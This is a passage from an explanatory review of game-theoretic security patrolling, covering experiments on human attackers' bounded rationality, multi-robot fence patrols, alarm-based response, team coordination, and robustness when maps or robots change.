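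The main experiment tested ten ways of placing the guards for each of seven sets of payoffs, with 80 to 91 people playing each combination. Players received 50 cents for taking part and gained or lost a cent per point. They did not learn how they had done until the end.

The best-reply model predicted people's choices poorly. In one test, 67% of players did not choose the gate it predicted. Quantal response was no better at predicting the most popular gate, but its predictions were much closer to how players' choices were spread across all eight gates.

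Yang and colleagues tested three defences that allowed for quantal response, one of which also assumed that people are drawn to the least guarded gate. On average, all three lost less than the defence planned for a perfect attacker in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and they did better than the worst-case defence in all seven. These differences were statistically significant. The perfect-attacker and worst-case defences could differ because the games were not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, as the paper notes, they are identical.

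One gate offered the attacker a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 10 for being caught, so two defences that allowed for only small mistakes by the attacker left it almost unguarded. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time one succeeded.

In an earlier round with 80 other players, the best fit was λ = 0.55 for payoffs between −10 and 10, so people chose a gate about 1.7 times as often as one worth a point less. λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If ten points correspond to the buyer's painting, which is worth 2 to the thief, 0.55 becomes 2.75, which is closer to the λ = 5 column than to the perfect thief. But there is no particular reason to expect a burglar to make mistakes as often as someone playing online for cents.

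Quantal response is only one of several models of imperfect choice. Another is prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and overestimate small probabilities. Defences based on it mostly did worse in the gate game. According to *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021), researchers have not agreed on which model fits people best. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* reports that attackers who play repeatedly adapt to their successes and failures, which earlier models ignored.

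### People against a patrol

The gate game has no patroller to watch, but in *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol*, Agmon and colleagues had 71 computer science students watch simulated robots circle a fence for 60 seconds and then choose where to get through. The students did not find out whether they had succeeded.

In one setting, the robots were eight segments apart and an intruder needed six turns to get through. MaxiMin, the patrol designed for a perfect attacker, continues forward with probability 0.70 at each step. It catches 24% of intruders at its weakest segment and 49% on average elsewhere, but only about 29% of the students found the weakest segment. Another patrol was designed for an intruder who picks one of the three weakest segments at random. It continues forward with probability 0.93, which lowers the chance of catching an intruder at the weakest segment to 11%.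 About half of the students chose one of its three weakest segments, where it catches 34% of intruders on average, and the other half had an 83% chance of being caught.

If these averages describe the students' choices well, MaxiMin would have caught about 42% of the students and the rival patrol about 58%. The rival would remain the better choice unless more than about 55% of intruders could reliably find the weakest segment. In the other setting, with robots 16 segments apart, the patrol designed for the most uncertainty again had the highest average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

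The earlier experiment by Agmon and colleagues with 68 students gave the opposite ranking in its last stage, when the students had three minutes to make repeated attempts with feedback. The two experiments used different rival patrols, but the results are consistent with people needing practice and feedback before they attack well enough to justify planning for a perfect attacker.

### Nobody seems to have tested people who can wait

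No published experiment appears to have had people play a patrolling security game as Basilico and colleagues define it, with one attempt and as long as they like to wait before making it. The three-minute stage with 68 students comes closest, since they could choose when to strike. But they had a deadline, and they lost only a little time if an attempt failed. In the 60-second experiment, the students chose where to strike but not when.

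Theory can't fill this gap, because it is unclear how quantal response applies to waiting. Suppose that both ends of the line are worth 1, attacks take three turns, and the guard tosses a coin. On average, the thief gains ½ by striking while she is at an end and ¼ by striking too early, while she is in X. With λ = 5 and a single choice among the six combinations of room and moment, he strikes too early about 13% of the time.

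Now suppose instead that the attacker decides every turn whether to strike one of the two rooms or wait, and values waiting at ½ because he expects to strike at a good moment later. He then strikes too early about 31% of the time, because each turn is another chance to make a mistake. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) applies quantal response to a game in which the attacker moves after seeing the defences, but it analyses only the defender's mistakes and leaves the attacker's to future work.

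## Other maps, more patrollers and alarms

Most of the results so far concern one patroller in a building that never changes, where she gets no signal that a break-in has begun. The same game can describe almost any other map, but the methods carry over only in part when the rules change, for instance when there are more patrollers or an alarm. A finished patrol can fail after one small change, such as a door closing or a robot breaking down.

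### Robots around a fence

The ring is the only kind of map with a fast method for a team of patrollers. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* divides a closed perimeter into segments that each take a robot one turn to cross, so a muddy stretch has more segments than a paved one of the same length. The robots are evenly spaced and move like those in the fence experiments. Each turn, they either all go forward, with probability p, or all reverse direction, which takes one turn. The intruder knows p and sees the robots.

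Suppose two robots guard a ring of eight segments, with three segments between each robot and the next. Each turn, a robot steps forward with probability p or turns round with probability 1 − p. An intruder needs two turns to get through. In that time, the robot behind the intruder reaches the nearest of the three segments with probability p and the middle one with probability p². It cannot reach the farthest, but the robot ahead can turn round and step back into it, with probability p(1 − p). The smallest of these three probabilities is largest at p = ½, where it is ¼. Robots that never turned round would always miss an intruder in the farthest segment.

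The general algorithm does the same for any gap. It expresses the chance of detection in each segment as a polynomial in p. The best p lies where two of these curves cross or where one of them peaks, so the algorithm only has to compare a limited number of points. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the gap between robots but does not depend on the number of robots, because every gap is alike.

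The robots stay evenly spaced because the intruder is patient. If the robots moved independently, some gaps would widen, and he would wait for a wide one. To turn together, they need either reliable communication or a shared source of random numbers, which they can get by starting identical random number generators from the same seed.

The method also covers open fences with two ends and robots on rails. Long-range sensors help most against quick intruders. With 16 segments between robots, an intruder who needs fewer than nine turns can always get through. If each robot can see three segments ahead, only intruders who need fewer than six turns can always get through.

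All of this depends on every segment being worth the same. Suppose one of the eight segments in the example is a gate worth 10 and the others are worth 1 each. Whatever p is, the intruder can wait until the gate is in the weakest position and get through at least three times out of four, for an average loss of at least 7.5. Keeping one robot at the gate would limit the loss to 1, but the rules on spacing and joint movement don't allow that. The 2014 paper leaves unequal targets and mixed teams of robots to future work. The 2012 patrolling security game allows unequal targets on any map, but only with one patroller, and its solver handled closed perimeters of at most 84 places.

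### Roads and pipelines

Alpern and colleagues also extend the map to road networks, where the attacker can strike at any point. If a round trip covers every road exactly once, the patroller's chance of catching the attacker is the length of the attack divided by the length of the trip. Most networks have no such trip, but if there are no dead ends and attacks are short, the patroller can do equally well with a tour that covers every road twice and never doubles straight back. The two visits to each point are then far enough apart that no single attack spans both, so each visit adds to the patroller's chance.

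Dead ends lower the patroller's chance of catching an attacker. Suppose three corridors, each 20 minutes long, meet at one junction, and an attack takes 10 minutes. On a ring of the same total length, she would catch one attacker in six, or about 17%. On the corridors, the attacker can limit her chance to at most 13% by striking one of the three dead ends with probability 0.4, at a random time, and otherwise striking a random point more than five minutes' walk from any of them.

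Longer attacks can be hard to analyze exactly, even on a tiny map. *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* (Garrec, 2018) studies two junctions joined by three roads that each take an hour to walk. If an attack lasts up to two hours, the patroller's best chance of catching the attacker is the attack's length divided by three hours. If it lasts four hours, she can always catch him. For lengths between two and four hours, the paper gives only bounds, which are 87% and 92% for a three-hour attack.

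These games also extend easily to teams. On a ring that takes an hour to walk round, one patroller catches a sixth of ten-minute attacks, two on opposite sides catch a third, and six evenly spaced patrollers catch them all. But the attacker in these games cannot see the patrollers. If he could, he would strike just after one had passed, and five would protect the ring no better than one. Likewise, two robots that steadily circle the eight-segment fence catch half of all two-turn intruders who strike blindly but none who watch, while robots that turn at random catch at least a quarter of either kind.

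### Teams on any map

On other maps, a team is harder to plan for because the attacker can react to the positions of all its members. Each added patroller multiplies the number of situations, as each remembered place did for a single patroller. Three patrollers on a map of 29 places can be in 24,389 situations, or 195,112 if each also carries a card with one of two numbers on it. The attacker can strike any target in any of these situations, so the number of constraints grows at the same rate. The ring avoids this growth only because its robots move together.

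Patrollers who decide independently each need only their own list of move probabilities, but calculating how well they protect the map still requires tracking every combination of their positions. Patrollers who coordinate use probabilities for their joint moves. In *Synthesizing Resilient Strategies for Infinite-Horizon Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2023) compute both kinds of patrol by gradient descent and compare them on five rooms in a row, A to E, with two patrollers. They judge each patrol by its worst case, the longest average wait for a visit to any room, starting from any situation that can arise.

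| Patrol | Longest average wait | If one patroller fails |
|---|---|---|
| One covers A and B, the other C, D and E | 3 turns | Some rooms get no visits |
| Both move at random, independently | 2.41 turns | Some rooms get no visits |
| Both move at random, in coordination | 2 turns | Some rooms get no visits |
| Both follow the same route, from opposite ends | 3 turns | 7 turns |

In the coordinated patrol, the patrollers are in B and D every second turn. On the turns between, they visit two of the rooms A, C and E. The next time they visit these rooms, they always include the one they just left out and toss a coin to choose between the other two. If they left out C, they must use a single coin toss to decide whether the patroller in B or the one in D goes there. If each tossed her own coin, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither went to C.

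The paper measures waiting times and has no deadline for attacks, but its results can be applied to a watchful thief. No fixed plan for two patrollers returns to every room within three turns, so a thief who needs three turns can always succeed against a fixed plan. The coordinated patrol catches him at least half the time.

As the last column of the table shows, a patrol that tolerates the loss of a patroller is less efficient while both are working. In this example it is also a fixed route, which the thief can exploit. Klaška and colleagues let the planner choose how much weight to give each concern.

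Researchers studying larger teams mostly try to keep the gaps between visits short, hoping that this also stops intruders. *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling* (2024) reports that no known strategy for robots that make their own decisions is designed directly against adversaries, and that a team's idleness score, which measures those gaps, does not always predict how well it does against them.

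### An alarm that does not say where

A guard may learn from a sensor that an attack has begun but not exactly where. For example, a drone over a game reserve may detect a truck without showing where the poachers are heading. In the 2015 alarm model by Basilico and colleagues, every attack sets off one of several signals, with known probabilities that depend on the target. The model assumes no missed attacks or false alarms.

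On the line A – X – B, suppose an attack takes two turns and the same bell rings for an attack on either room. Without the bell, a guard who moves about catches at most half of all thieves, because a thief can strike while she is in X, when she has time to reach only one room. With the bell, she can catch every thief by standing in A. When it rings, she checks A, then walks to B and arrives on the second turn. If an attack takes only one turn, she should wait in X and toss a coin to choose a room when the bell rings. She then catches half of all thieves, whereas without the bell she would catch none who struck at the right moment.

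In both cases she stands still until the alarm, and the paper proves that this is always best when every attack raises a signal. The thief can see her, so if she walked around, he would strike when she was in the worst place to respond from. She should therefore stay in the best place to respond from, instead of patrolling as she does in the basic game.

Garrec finds a similar result for open ground when the alarm gives the exact location. The patroller waits at one point, runs straight to the attack when the alarm sounds, and succeeds if the attack is close enough. The attacker in this model cannot see her, so she does best to choose her waiting point at random.

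The remaining problem is how the guard should respond to an alarm, which the paper calls the signal-response game. The thief chooses a target, and the guard chooses a route that reaches each of its targets before an attack there could finish. Suppose three rooms open off a hall, an attack takes three turns and one bell serves all three rooms. From the hall, the guard can check two rooms in time. Her best response is to choose one of the three pairs of rooms at random, which catches two thirds of thieves. The best memoryless patrol without a bell catches one third. If one bell served rooms 1 and 2 and another served room 3, she could catch every thief.

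A linear programme finds the best probability for each route. The patroller needs only one route for each set of targets she can reach, and she can drop any set that lies inside a larger one she can also reach. Listing these sets is easy on a line or a ring, where each set is determined by how far she goes in each direction, so the number of sets grows only with the square of the number of targets. On an arbitrary map, finding out whether she can reach every target in time is as hard as finding a path that visits every place exactly once. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best response on every map. The problem is also hard on trees with many branches, but not on trees with a fixed number of branch ends.

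The planner also has to compare waiting places. Even if she knows a route that reaches every target from one place, it can still be hard to tell whether such a route exists from a neighboring place, so in the worst case she has to solve the problem again for each one.

Basilico and colleagues tested their algorithms on random maps built to be difficult, in which every place was a target. The exact method became too slow beyond about 16 targets. On maps small enough to solve exactly, a faster approximate method achieved at least 80% of the best value on average.

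### When alarms fail

On the line with two-turn attacks, suppose the bell misses some attacks, as real sensors do. A guard who waits in A loses B whenever the bell fails. But if she walks around, a thief can strike while she is in X and escape half the time, even if the bell always works. Waiting is therefore best as long as the bell misses no more than half of attacks. Above that, she should ignore it and patrol by coin toss. The paper gives two maps of its own on which waiting remains best, one with up to 25% of attacks missed and the other with up to 50%.

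This tolerance depends heavily on the map and the attack. If attacks on the line take four turns, walking back and forth catches every thief without a bell, so waiting becomes the worse choice as soon as the bell misses anything. De Nittis and Gatti report that waiting can be arbitrarily inefficient when alarms miss attacks. *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in general, waiting is best when few attacks go undetected, while touring some of the targets and listening for the alarm is better when many do. Finding the best strategy is then PSPACE-hard, as it is for long fixed routes.

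The 2015 paper also has an example based on the Expo 2015 site in Milan, where standing still remained the best strategy with alarm error rates of up to 30%. The paper calls these errors false positives, but its model has none, so they are probably missed attacks.

The 2015 paper leaves the problem of false alarms open. The guard in A has to set off for B as soon as the alarm rings, or she will arrive too late. A thief who sees a false alarm draw her into X can strike then and escape half the time. She could ignore some alarms at random, but then she would also ignore some real ones, and finding the best balance requires a new model.

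### Several guards and one alarm

The 2017 paper extends the result on waiting to teams. If the alarm never fails, each guard should wait at a chosen place and respond from there. This removes most of the growth in the number of joint positions, because the guards are always in the same places when the alarm goes off.

The first step is to work out how many guards the building needs for one of them to be able to reach each target in time. On a ring of 12 places with two-turn attacks, each guard can cover her own place and two on either side, so three guards are enough. A fast algorithm finds the smallest number of guards needed on any ring or tree. On arbitrary maps, the problem is as hard as covering a set with as few subsets as possible, and fast approximate methods have weaker guarantees as the map grows.

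The guards also need to agree on who goes where. Suppose two guards wait in the hall with three rooms, an attack takes one turn, and the bell does not show which room is under attack. If a control room sends the guards to a random pair of rooms, they catch two thirds of thieves. If they cannot communicate and each chooses at random, the most they can guarantee is 62%. To do this, each guard is assigned a different room, goes there 62% of the time, and otherwise goes to the third room. The paper models such situations as games between an attacker and a team whose members can coordinate to different degrees. Its algorithms handled more than 100 targets and 15 guards, and performed almost as well as the best solution. The patrolling methods can handle only much smaller problems, but this result applies only to alarms that never fail.

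### When the building changes

A patrol computed in advance can lose all its value after a small change. On the line with four-turn attacks, a guard who walks back and forth catches everyone. If the door between A and X sticks and each passage through it takes two turns, her round takes six turns, and a thief who attacks B as she leaves always succeeds. Closing a passage altogether is worse, since her instructions may include moves she can no longer make.

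Losing a robot has the same effect. Suppose four robots guard a ring of 36 segments, with eight segments between neighbours, and an intruder needs six turns. With the best turning probability, they catch him at least 24% of the time. If one robot stops, one gap grows to 17 segments, and he always gets through by entering where no robot can reach him within six turns. To recover, the other three must spread out evenly again and recalculate their turning probability. Going forward five times out of six, they then catch him at least 6.7% of the time.

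If a change lasts for days and the map is small enough, the planner can solve the game again. Robots have to adapt as they patrol when conditions change faster. Ward, Richards and Hunt (2025), in *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol*, simulated teams of up to 16 robots on two maps, using three strategies in which each robot chooses its next stop each time it reaches one. In one set of tests, travel through passages slowed to a tenth of its normal speed for long, random periods. When the robots ignored these slowdowns, average idleness rose to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its normal level.

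The proposed remedy was for each robot to time its walks and share the results, with old measurements drifting back towards the average for the whole map. Under the blockages, this cut idleness by 21% to 23% for two of the strategies and by 4% for the third, which gives little weight to distances. Robots with perfect knowledge of every passage cut it by 32%, 29% and 7%, but idleness was still more than twice its normal level. When conditions changed very quickly, the measurements were out of date almost at once and did not help.

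In a simulation based on predicted traffic between 16 places in Bristol, even perfect knowledge improved idleness by only 1.8%. Congestion slowed most roads at the same time, so the best road usually stayed the best. Ward and colleagues conclude that a team can sometimes safely ignore large changes that affect all routes alike. This holds for idleness, but a thief who needs a fixed number of minutes benefits from any delay to the patrollers, even one that affects all roads equally.

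*Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) simulates robot failures. Each robot chooses a new destination when it reaches its current one, and when some robots failed, the others divided up the area again without instructions. The idleness scores are adjusted for the number of robots still working, so they show that the remaining robots stayed efficient, but not that the area was as well covered as before.

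Neither study includes an attacker. They show that robots can keep visiting places after a change, but an attacker looks for the longest gap between visits, which an average does not reveal. Kůr and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, has worked in unknown surroundings for patrols with a fixed end. That does not show it would work in the endless game, where an attacker can wait for the period just after a change, before the robots have adapted.

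### Tests on robots

Game-theoretic patrols have had little testing outside the mathematical models that produce them. De Nittis and Gatti cite a trial in the robot simulator USARSim. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* used three real robots, but they followed RAND, a simple random rule not optimised with a game-theoretic model.

Some security games guide real patrols. According to Alpern and colleagues, the United States Coast Guard uses one to schedule patrols in the Port of Boston, and the PAWS system has planned patrols against poachers in the field. These systems plan the schedule in advance and are closer to the airport checkpoint program than to a game in which the attacker watches and chooses when to attack.

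No one seems to have published a field trial of a patrolling security game, with either robots or human guards. There is therefore no direct evidence of how much protection such a patrol gives when a robot arrives late, a sensor fails or a real intruder has been watching the patrol.
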